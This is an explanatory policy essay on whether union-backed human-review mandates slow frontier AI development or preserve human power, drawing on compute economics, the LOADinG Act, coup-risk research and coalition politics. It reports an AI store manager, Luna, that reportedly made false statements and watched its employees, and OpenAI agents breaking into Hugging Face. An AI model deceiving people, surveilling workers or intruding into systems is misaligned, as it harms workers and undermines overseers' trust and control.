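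Anthropic does have other things to spend its money on, including about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and must pay for much of that capacity even if it goes unused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if revenue grew fivefold in a year when the company had planned for tenfold growth, "then you go bankrupt". A sudden mandate covering half of all use might do that kind of damage. But even a bankruptcy might not slow the industry for long, because rivals could hire the researchers and rent the chips.

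Investors might react more strongly than customers. They pay for revenue they expect in the future, so a law that appeared to close a large market for good could cost a developer far more in investment than in sales. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, but they lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). This drop of a quarter or more did not stop investors from funding Anthropic, which in November raised more than any company had in a stock market debut.

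### What would developers do with the spare chips?

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve customers, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The company treats all its compute as a single shared resource, so it can move chips between uses.

Slower deployment might make development slightly faster for about a year. If customers used Claude 15% less and no other customers made up the difference, Anthropic would have up to 4% of its compute to spare. It would already have committed to pay for most of that compute and could use it to train models, which would give its researchers up to 6% more compute than before.

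This effect is small and would probably not last. When Anthropic runs short of computing capacity, it buys more at short notice, usually at a higher price. If demand fell, it might buy less of this expensive compute. After a year or two it could also order fewer chips, and then the lost revenue would matter more than the spare capacity.

A restricted market could also push a company to use its best models internally. Chips that can't profitably serve a hospital can still run agents that do AI research. AI already does a growing share of that research, and none of the union-backed mandates covers it. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Unions aren't the reason for that plan, but a mandate that made customers less profitable would give Anthropic another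 reason to pursue it.

A company would shift towards internal use only so far, because research earns nothing until someone buys the result. If investors thought a mandate had closed a market permanently, they would also fund less research aimed at it. The shift is therefore most likely if developers expect the mandate to be temporary. They could build more capable models while they waited for it to expire, and fewer people outside the company would see what those models could do. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to divide its compute, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was happening.

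### Moving the work elsewhere

Employers can avoid a state's mandate by moving the work to a state without one. A hospital can't move bedside care, and a truck has to use the roads between its origin and destination, but an insurer can process claims almost anywhere. About 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra (2026), a private research firm. Large companies are the most likely to have offices in several states.

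If half of the lost use moved elsewhere, the loss would shrink from 1.5% to 0.75% and the delay from five days to two and a half. The figure of one half is also invented, and there is little direct evidence about how much AI use would move.

Developers would have no reason to relocate, because these mandates apply where a customer uses a model. Anthropic could keep training Claude in the same place and sell it in other states. By contrast, a developer could move its research to escape a law that restricted training. A national mandate would be harder for customers to avoid than a state one, and it would also apply to an American hospital that bought its AI from a foreign company. Foreign developers would gain an advantage only if they had large markets elsewhere that American companies couldn't easily reach.

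### Could human tasks hold back everything else?

Some economists have a different reason to think that keeping people in certain jobs could slow growth. When several tasks are all necessary, improving one makes the others the bottleneck. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017, and Charles Jones has since developed it into a theory of "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

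Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for programming and 10 for decisions by people. If AI makes the programming 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if the programming took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so faster programming can never make the project more than ten times faster.

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so in a model where weak links strongly limit output, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. People would still have to build houses and look after patients. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the main benefit of automation comes from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. They estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points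 a year faster than that of people doing the same kinds of task. A law that keeps a person in a job prevents that gain while it is in force.

How much this matters depends on how soon AI could have removed the weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that the paper's forecasts include output only 4% higher by 2040. In the paper's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by then. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. If Bayesian Investor is right, a legal requirement for human workers would hold back much more growth, because AI could otherwise have done their jobs.

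A human-in-the-loop requirement slows only the work that depends on the step it covers. Requiring a nurse to assess every patient adds no time to an AI research project. AI research needs chips, electricity and people who can choose good experiments, and it doesn't depend on human review of dismissals. Requiring human drivers might slightly increase the cost of delivering servers. Rules for power companies could matter more, since data centres use so much electricity, but only if human review reduced the supply or delayed new connections.

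Economic models treat AI progress and permission to use AI separately. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), for example, has one function for when technology makes it possible to automate a task and another for when society allows it, so a task can remain human long after machines could do it. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, doesn't yet include laws that stop companies from automating an occupation, though its developers name them as a bottleneck they may add.

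*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that a preference for having humans do some tasks is very unlikely to keep growth slow. It argues that those tasks would have to be a very large part of what people want, and that even if total output stopped accelerating, other physical quantities might not. A law can be stricter than a preference, since it binds people who would rather use the machine. But even under such a law, the number of chips used for AI research could multiply in a country whose hospitals had barely changed. Anthropic's revenue has already grown about thirteenfold in a year, while, as Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*, US economic growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

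Jones also warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even though they delay its benefits. If every link in a chain is necessary, an attacker has to break only one. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory even if no hospital had adopted that AI.

Requiring humans to do a task could slow frontier development considerably if the task were part of AI research. In the 100-day project, a law might require people to keep making the decisions that take them ten days, which would limit the speed-up to ten times. But legislators would also have to protect the time people spend on those decisions. If people began to approve whatever the AI suggested and finished in one day, the project could go 100 times faster and still comply with a rule that a human must decide.

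## Does requiring human workers preserve human power?

The argument that requiring human workers preserves human power depends on their ability to refuse. If a law required people to choose an AI company's experiments, for example, the company couldn't do its research without their cooperation. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office or a police force, and some researchers think much of ordinary people's influence comes from being able to refuse in this way.

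### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

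Payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Most people can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI did that work more cheaply, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and companies would have less reason to grow coffee for people who couldn't pay for it.

Governments also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and clerks. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens, and the same might be true of a state funded by AI profits. In culture, ideologies that ruined the communities holding them have usually died out with those communities. If AI systems could write and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive without human followers.

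Humans could lose power even if no AI system rebels. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby against laws that protect workers. If the government responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. They might live comfortably with very little influence, or in the worst case be unable to afford land, energy and food.

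The evidence for this is indirect. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, probably because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians listen to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway and its pensioners both belong to societies that still need most adults to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. People who noticed their influence shrinking might well interrupt AI's advance, and a human-in-the-loop mandate is one way to try.

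Kulveit and colleagues include such mandates among their possible remedies, along with limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, but expect these rules to serve "mostly as stopgaps". They argue that companies will try harder to get around a rule the more value it sacrifices, and that if only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. They still think stopgaps could be useful steps towards something more durable, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

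### Leaders who no longer need anyone

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry more about what powerful people and institutions would do. Governments need citizens to have an economy or an army, and companies that need talented staff have to pay them well, so citizens and staff have bargaining power. Once AI can do the work, the powerful have less reason to care about anyone else. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, adds that AI would also make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge.

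Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions and to keep people economically relevant by developing different technology. This differs from keeping people employed by law. A hospital has its own reasons to keep a nurse if she and good software do better together than the software alone. But if the law requires the hospital to employ her when she adds nothing, it has a reason to lobby against that law.

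*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. Anyone trying to take over a country has needed help from many people, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems built to be loyal to him would not have to persuade people to help.

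A single refusal is rarely enough to stop an order, though. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. A court martial sent him to prison, and his troops entered the city under other officers.

The number of people involved therefore matters a lot. Suppose an illegal plan requires the help of 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If AI cuts the number of officials to 20, the chance that the plan stays secret rises to 82%. Real officials don't decide independently, because they fear the same leader and watch their colleagues. But a law that requires one human to approve a decision would preserve very little of this restraint, especially if the leader chose the human.

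Davidson and colleagues mostly propose safeguards for the AI itself. They want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and they want auditors to check the systems for hidden loyalties. If AI systems reliably refused, human soldiers and officials would matter less as a restraint. Until someone can show that the systems are reliable in this way, it seems unwise to remove the people who might refuse.

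### New York dropped the review and kept the jobs

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act is a good test of the argument because the version legislators passed contained both a human-review requirement and protections for public employees' jobs. The bill did not address employment when it was introduced in June 2023. Legislators added the job protections a year later, three days before passing it, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that opposes the law.

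The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 barred state agencies from using automated systems without "meaningful human review" to help deliver public benefits or for functions that materially affected people's rights or safety. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions. These conditions overlap with those that unions later sought for California's grid engineers, but they didn't guarantee reviewers enough time or protect them from punishment.

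The law's other half said that automated systems could not cost state employees their posts, hours or pay. Agencies also couldn't transfer employees' existing duties to such a system. Legislators then amended the law three times:

| Date signed | Human review | Job protection |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required for functions affecting benefits, rights or safety | State employees, including a ban on giving automated systems their future duties |
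| February 2025 | Repealed | State employees, for existing duties only |
| December 2025 | Partly restored, within impact assessments | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges |

Neither version of the review requirement took effect. After the first repeal, agencies only had to list the tools they used for employment decisions, and the state had to keep an inventory of its AI systems, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*.

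Unions were open about what they wanted from the law. The president of the Public Employees Federation called it "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce" (PEF, 2024). CSEA, another large public-sector union, presents it to members as protection from displacement in its leaflet *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). PSC-CUNY, the union for staff at the City University of New York, says it worked with the state teachers' union and the bill's sponsors to extend the law. The public record doesn't show what any union said in the private negotiations that removed human review, so unions may have traded it away or tried to save it and failed.

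The surviving half, the ban on transferring duties, may be more useful for preserving human power. The review requirement would have let a benefits office give its decisions to software and keep a few people to check them. The ban keeps caseworkers making the decisions. If a governor wanted to cut off benefits in a town that had voted against her, she would still need many caseworkers to cooperate.

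The Manhattan Institute interprets the ban in much the same way but objects to it. It argues that the law keeps AI away from almost any task civil servants now perform, even if no one would lose a job, and that the public will get slower, more expensive services. This drawback is real. In a British trial the institute cites, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

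The ban also has a large gap, because the first amendment removed the original law's coverage of duties that employees would ordinarily perform in future. If a city sets up a drone surveillance unit next year, it could argue that AI may run the unit from the start because no employee does that work now. As new kinds of work replace old ones, the law would cover less and less of what the government does. The law may expire before that matters, because the whole arrangement ends on 1 July 2028, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026).

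### A shop with an AI manager

An AI agent in San Francisco is already managing people. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

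*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about the shop, watched its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. AI wrote that summary too, so it is weak evidence for the details.

Luna's two full-time employees formally work for a human employer, Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported. The company's Lukas Petersson says its businesses have no human "decision-makers", although they still need people for physical work.

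Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had written the attendance policy but forgot it and had to be told to look it up. But according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs asked Luna to review the attendance records, and Luna suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Andon Labs staff seem to have had more influence on the decision than the headlines suggest.

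If California's SB 947 had already applied, Andon Labs could not have left the dismissal entirely to Luna, and if it relied primarily on the agent, a person would have had to corroborate the decision. A person could corroborate 17 late arrivals from an attendance record in a few minutes. But, as with the warehouse worker's timecards, the record might not have shown the real cause of the lateness, which could have been errors in Luna's own schedules.

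SB 947 would have left Luna free to do nearly everything else, including hiring people, setting their hours, choosing the stock and spending the money. The bill doesn't even seem to stop an agent from asking one shop assistant, whose hours the agent controls, to corroborate another's dismissal.

The EU's Platform Work Directive wouldn't cover an ordinary shop with two employees. If an AI agent ran a courier app in Spain, a person would have to decide whether to close a courier's account, but the agent could still choose which cities to enter and how to invest the profits.

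Luna's shop also suggests that employing people may not preserve their power. Its assistants could close the shop by walking out, since someone has to stack the shelves, but Luna took over the manager's work first. A company could employ thousands of people to carry boxes while AI decided where all the boxes went. Those people could still strike over pay or refuse a dangerous order, but they might never learn enough about the business to know what they were helping it do. New York's ban on transferring duties handles this better because it protects a supervisor's work as well as a clerk's.

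### A job that exists only by law

Workers have bargaining power because employers need them. If an employer needs a worker only because the law requires one, the employer can remove that need by changing the law, and has more reason to try as AI improves. Suppose an official costs $80,000 a year and software could do the same work for $5,000. Repealing the requirement would save $75,000 a year per job, and the official would find it harder every year to justify the expense to voters.

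The workers would also become less able to resist repeal. Their unions would have fewer members and less money, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, politicians would have less reason to listen to them. As long as the law remained in force, a strike would still stop work, but it would also draw attention to the trouble the law was causing.

A 1937 agreement between American railways and the firemen's union kept firemen on most diesel locomotives, even though only steam locomotives needed them to tend a boiler. When a dispute over these jobs threatened to cause a national strike in 1963, Congress sent the matter to arbitrators, who let the railways eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The union had kept those jobs for a quarter of a century, but its threat to strike, which should have been its best protection, helped bring about the law that ended them.

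Legal protection is especially fragile when it is meant to restrain the government. In March 2025 President Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many federal agencies, citing national security. A leader who expected officials to resist him would have a reason to weaken their unions first, and someone planning a coup would be willing to break employment law.

Someone in a legally required job can do more than the objection assumes while the requirement lasts, although the objection is right that a legal requirement can't permanently replace being useful. She sees things that outsiders don't, and if the law requires her signature, the work can't lawfully go ahead without it. Even a leader who ignores the law can't replace soldiers and officials immediately, because AI systems that can do their work take time to buy, install and test. A ban on transferring their duties to AI could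 prevent him from building up that capacity while courts and legislatures could still enforce the ban.

People in legally required jobs also have a reason to organise and defend them. The best evidence comes from New York, where the legislature twice repealed human review but kept the job protections, which continued to spread to new employers. Human review had no comparable group whose livelihoods depended on it. Oversight may therefore last longer if it is part of somebody's job, though one state can't establish a general rule.

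Unions will also defend such work without a special law. The Manhattan Institute reports that in September 2025, CSEA filed a charge against Nassau County's district attorney for using automated systems to enter case information, work its members had previously done. The union held a "Rally Against the Bot" the next month. It acted mainly because members were losing overtime, but the public also learned from the dispute some of what the prosecutor's office had automated.

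Unions could get such information much earlier under S10025, a New York bill. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, it would require public employers to notify unions at least twelve months before starting to acquire AI. The state has been a poor source of this information. An April 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that New York had no working inventory of its AI systems and no process for checking whether agencies followed its policy on human oversight.

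A law that gives workers more power to refuse a would-be dictator's illegal orders will sometimes also help them obstruct legal orders from elected officials. Police unions, for example, have often fought reforms that elected governments wanted.

### Which jobs would have to be protected?

To restrain a leader, the law would have to protect people whose refusal could stop something important. The table compares some of their jobs with what unions have won or asked for.

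| Work | What people could refuse to do | Union-backed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Use force against civilians | None; federal law bars unions for serving troops |
| Policing and public administration | Make unlawful arrests or cut off benefits | New York's ban on transferring existing duties, until July 2028 |
| Electricity and gas | Cut off supplies to a city | SB 1011 in California, which failed |
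| Frontier AI research | Train or release a dangerous model | The right to refuse work that Google DeepMind's organisers want |
| Trucking | Move supplies | Driver-in bills, which governors vetoed in California and Colorado |

The military matters most for preventing a coup, and American unions can do the least there. A legislature could still limit the use of autonomous weapons inside the country, or require enough human soldiers in each unit that a commander couldn't act without their cooperation. Unions wouldn't be necessary for either measure, but supporters would have to care about it as much as New York's public employees care about their jobs.

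New York's law comes closest to what the argument requires. On a plain reading, it covers city police as well as caseworkers, though the Manhattan Institute found no court or agency decision that interprets its key terms. For the other jobs in the table, unions have mostly failed to win such requirements or have only begun to ask for them. They have had more success with ordinary dismissals and nursing, where the requirements matter a great deal to the people involved but give them little power to stop a government or an AI company.

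Unions sometimes look beyond their members' jobs. In its own magazine, PEF claims credit for New York's new law requiring large AI developers to assess risks and disclose safety information (Walker, 2026). But the law doesn't require developers to keep any particular human job, so it does nothing to preserve their staff's power to refuse.

Protecting a few important jobs would also not address Kulveit and colleagues' broader worry about the economy. If AI did most of the work, legally required jobs would not make the government depend on its citizens for taxes again. If the state collected $100 billion from AI companies, paid $10 billion of it to officials whose jobs the law protected, and taxed their wages at 30%, it would only get back $3 billion of its own money. Those officials might still be able to stop an illegal order, though.

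## Should people who fear losing control of AI support these mandates?

A human-in-the-loop mandate that does little to control AI could still be worth supporting if it won useful allies for people who fear losing control and had few downsides for them. Unions have millions of members and a record of getting bills passed, while AI safety advocates mostly have expertise. The advocates disagree about whether to ally with unions, and some argue that protecting jobs now would make dangerous research harder to stop later.

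### What voters told the unions' pollster

Human review is very popular. In a poll that the AFL-CIO released on 12 May 2026, 95% of respondents supported a proposal to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues that affect individual workers and their employment. Pollsters surveyed 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an oversample of 364 union members, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*.

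The federation sponsored the poll and conducted it with David Binder Research, and the wording made it easy to agree. The pollsters didn't mention cost or delay, or ask what the human should have to do. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that a separate survey by the federation and Data for Progress found 79% support for human oversight. That is still a large majority, but the gap between the two polls suggests that support depends partly on the question.

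The AFL-CIO claims in its press release *New Polling* that working people "overwhelmingly trust unions" to deliver these protections, but only 38% of voters rated unions positively on the threat to jobs from AI, and 12% rated them negatively. Unions still came first, ahead of the Democratic Party at 17%, the Republicans at 10% and employers at 6%.

These results provide little evidence of respondents' views on frontier AI development. The closest item, which 85% supported, was about giving workers a say in how technology for their work is designed and developed. Someone could support that and have no opinion about who should approve a training run.

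### What union leaders said about the pace of AI

On 16 April 2026, leaders of several large unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders to criticise the people who run AI companies. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted human beings to be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted workers to get a fair share of the profits, and has pressed for a 32-hour week, Axios reported.

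Later that month, Shuler explained her worry about speed by applying a bank's projection that AI would displace 7% of workers to a workforce of 163 million, which comes to about 11 million people. She called for laws to restrain employers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). Shuler, Weingarten and Fain are not reported to have asked for limits on training more capable models.

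Sanders did ask for something close to that. He opened the April event by calling for a moratorium on data centres, according to AFT, the teachers' union. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* says his bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would enact "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity. Frontier models are trained in data centres, so this bill would affect their developers much more directly than a rule about truck drivers or dismissals.

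Unions are split over a moratorium on data centre construction. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, called the unchecked growth of data centres a public health, environmental and workers' rights crisis. But the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against a moratorium, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, the president of its Massachusetts branch and other leaders made clear they didn't support one either, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

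The building trades, which include some of the country's strongest unions, would oppose a campaign to slow frontier AI development because their members build the data centres. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman praised those workers in a joint statement with the trades' national organisation, and that Google gave $10 million to a union-backed programme that trains electricians. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, argued that the data centres would get built even if his members refused the work.

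### The case for joining forces

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people who have power of their own. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he predicts that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these issues as symptoms of the problem that worries safety advocates, which is that a few investors and executives are gaining enormous power unchecked.

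John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about human extinction but believes "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". A 2025 poll that Transformer cites gives this view some support, since existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that AI safety should treat the future of work as a priority in its own right. None of these people makes a detailed case for human review, though. Brookings, a think tank, comes closer when it classes human-in-the-loop rules as "brakes" that give workers time to adjust, but its concern is their economic security.

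Another argument for supporting the mandates now is that legal definitions and enforcement take years to develop. Once SB 947, California's law on automated dismissals, applies in July 2027, a state agency will be able to question employers about their software. Courts may eventually decide what it means to rely "primarily" on a machine. Legislators could reuse those decisions, or the law's burden of proof, when companies give AI agents more serious work.

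Much of this experience would not carry over to frontier models, because an inspector who has learned to read personnel files can't necessarily read the records of a training run. A House draft discussed below would have a different body, in the federal Commerce Department, oversee frontier developers.

Unions and AI safety groups have begun to cooperate in a small way. In spring 2026, the AFL-CIO and several large unions signed a letter to Congress alongside the AI safety groups Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling for federal protections for workers and for states to stay free to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, added its name later, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The letter doesn't call for any limit on frontier development,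 so the safety groups have backed the unions' agenda without yet receiving similar support for their own.

### Why some safety advocates would keep their distance

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Anton Leicht predicted in 2025 that arguments about jobs would crowd out everything else in AI policy. Voters notice and care about job losses, and politicians are practiced at promising to protect jobs. Leicht expected politicians to respond with familiar measures, including oversight requirements that slow AI adoption. A legislator who had passed one of these measures might feel little pressure to take up a bill about catastrophic risk.

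Leicht saw problems with every alternative. Safety advocates who sided with threatened workers would find it harder to persuade officials who wanted rapid progress. If they sided with the developers, they would share the blame when the public turned against AI. If they stayed neutral, they might find no politician willing to fight for an expensive safety measure. He has since argued against building a popular movement. He told Transformer that a badly run one could damage the advocates' credibility as experts and the public's broad support for regulation, which he considers their best assets.

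Senator Jerry McNerney's bills are a small test of the crowding-out argument. Only SB 947, on dismissals, became law, while both of his infrastructure bills failed, including the union-sponsored SB 1011. Perhaps the legislature was willing to pass only one of them, or perhaps unions fought hardest for the one that protected the most workers. Three bills are too few to tell which, but union support didn't guarantee that an infrastructure bill would pass.

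Weak review might also satisfy voters who want real control. They want a human to make the final decision, and politicians can now tell them that California has a law for that, even though the reviewer may only reread the data the software used. Ben Green's warning about false reassurance from human oversight applies here too. Voters who believe people are already in charge of AI have less reason to ask who can stop a dangerous test at OpenAI.

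Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, want labour movements as allies in seeking an international ban on frontier AI research. They think workers would demand a ban if AI took many jobs quickly. If it took them slowly, people would have time to find other work, governments could calm them with small concessions, and those who lost out might blame themselves for not retraining. Policies that soften the shock could therefore prevent the backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that supporters of a ban might need to oppose such policies in the short run, including labour protections, and even speed up automation.

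They also argue that a ban on deployment would not restrict research. Investors could fund more capable models while waiting for the ban to end, and companies would then release those models suddenly, without gradual real-world testing.

A human-in-the-loop mandate is much weaker than a ban on deployment, so this danger would be smaller. There is also a tension in the argument. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass unemployment to arrive before dangerous models because developers must keep launching products to convince investors that AI will be profitable. If that is right, a deployment ban would cut off much of the money for research, unless investors were confident the ban would soon end.

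Recent events don't fit their timing very well either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before AI had caused mass unemployment. Voters also seem able to get angry about AI without losing their jobs to it. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

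Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is "ethically dubious" and that rapid job losses could help authoritarians. They also see that unions wouldn't trust people who had done nothing to prevent automation, so they suggest that some safety advocates speed up automation while others build the coalition. A union leader who discovered this arrangement would have good reason to leave the coalition.

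Unions also might not use any new influence to promote safety. In an older Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one commenter expected unions at AI companies to want rapid commercialisation, because unions mainly serve their own members. Another replied that staff without shares gain less from taking risks than management does. The building trades' position on data centres supports the first commenter's view, although those unions represent people who build for AI companies rather than people who work at them.

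### Is the safety argument a cover for protecting jobs?

Opponents of the mandates often accuse unions of using safety arguments to protect jobs. In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute discusses the Teamsters' lawsuit over driverless trucks in California. He concedes that the state may have skipped a required economic study, but notes that the union wants the rules repealed rather than the study done. He concludes that the union's talk of public safety serves "to conceal a labor protection argument".

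The point about the lawsuit is fair, but supporters of these rules don't always hide their interest in jobs. Paul Feeney, the Massachusetts senator behind a bill to require safety operators in autonomous vehicles, wanted rules "that keep people safe and employed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. A union can care about both, and its interest in jobs doesn't make its safety claims false.

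Supporting these mandates puts safety advocates' credibility at greater risk than unions'. People expect the Teamsters to defend drivers, but a researcher who endorses a driver requirement as a safety measure implies that good evidence supports it, and the evidence is thin. If driverless trucks later prove much safer than trucks with drivers, people may remember her endorsement and doubt her warnings about a frontier model.

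Delaying useful systems would also do harm. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which the Inquirer describes as a tech industry trade group, warned that the AFL-CIO's "Luddite-inspired" campaign would slow wage and economic growth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents tech companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers many kinds of state law, so it can't show what human review would cost.

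### Do the same federal measures threaten both groups?

Efforts to preempt state AI laws are a practical test of the alliance between unions and safety advocates. If a federal law would override both workplace rules and frontier-safety rules, the two groups have a strong reason to fight it together. If it would spare one kind of rule, supporters of that kind could accept a deal that gives up the other.

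| Federal measure | State rules on workplace AI | State rules on frontier development | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Barred | Barred | Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Exposed to federal lawsuits | Exposed to federal lawsuits | An order, which has no power to repeal state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Barred if they "unduly burden" the use of AI | Barred | A recommendation to Congress |
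| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Allowed | Barred for three years | Its authors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Allowed | New duties barred in three areas | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, as its Democratic author would revise it | Probably allowed | Barred only if weaker than the federal law | Full text not released |

The White House framework threatens both kinds of law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026), states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which would rule out laws like SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Under the framework, states also shouldn't unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. An employer can generally dismiss someone for repeated lateness without asking a second person to corroborate the decision.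 SB 947 requires corroboration only when the employer relies primarily on software, so a court might find the burden undue.

The executive order also covers both kinds of law. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. By May, several of its other steps had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Colorado replaced its broad AI law that month, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's original one.

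In Congress, however, the leading proposals separate the two agendas. The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have let states regulate how AI is used but not how companies build it, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A safety advocate might have accepted that trade, while a union could have ignored it because the workplace laws it supports would have survived whether or not the draft passed.

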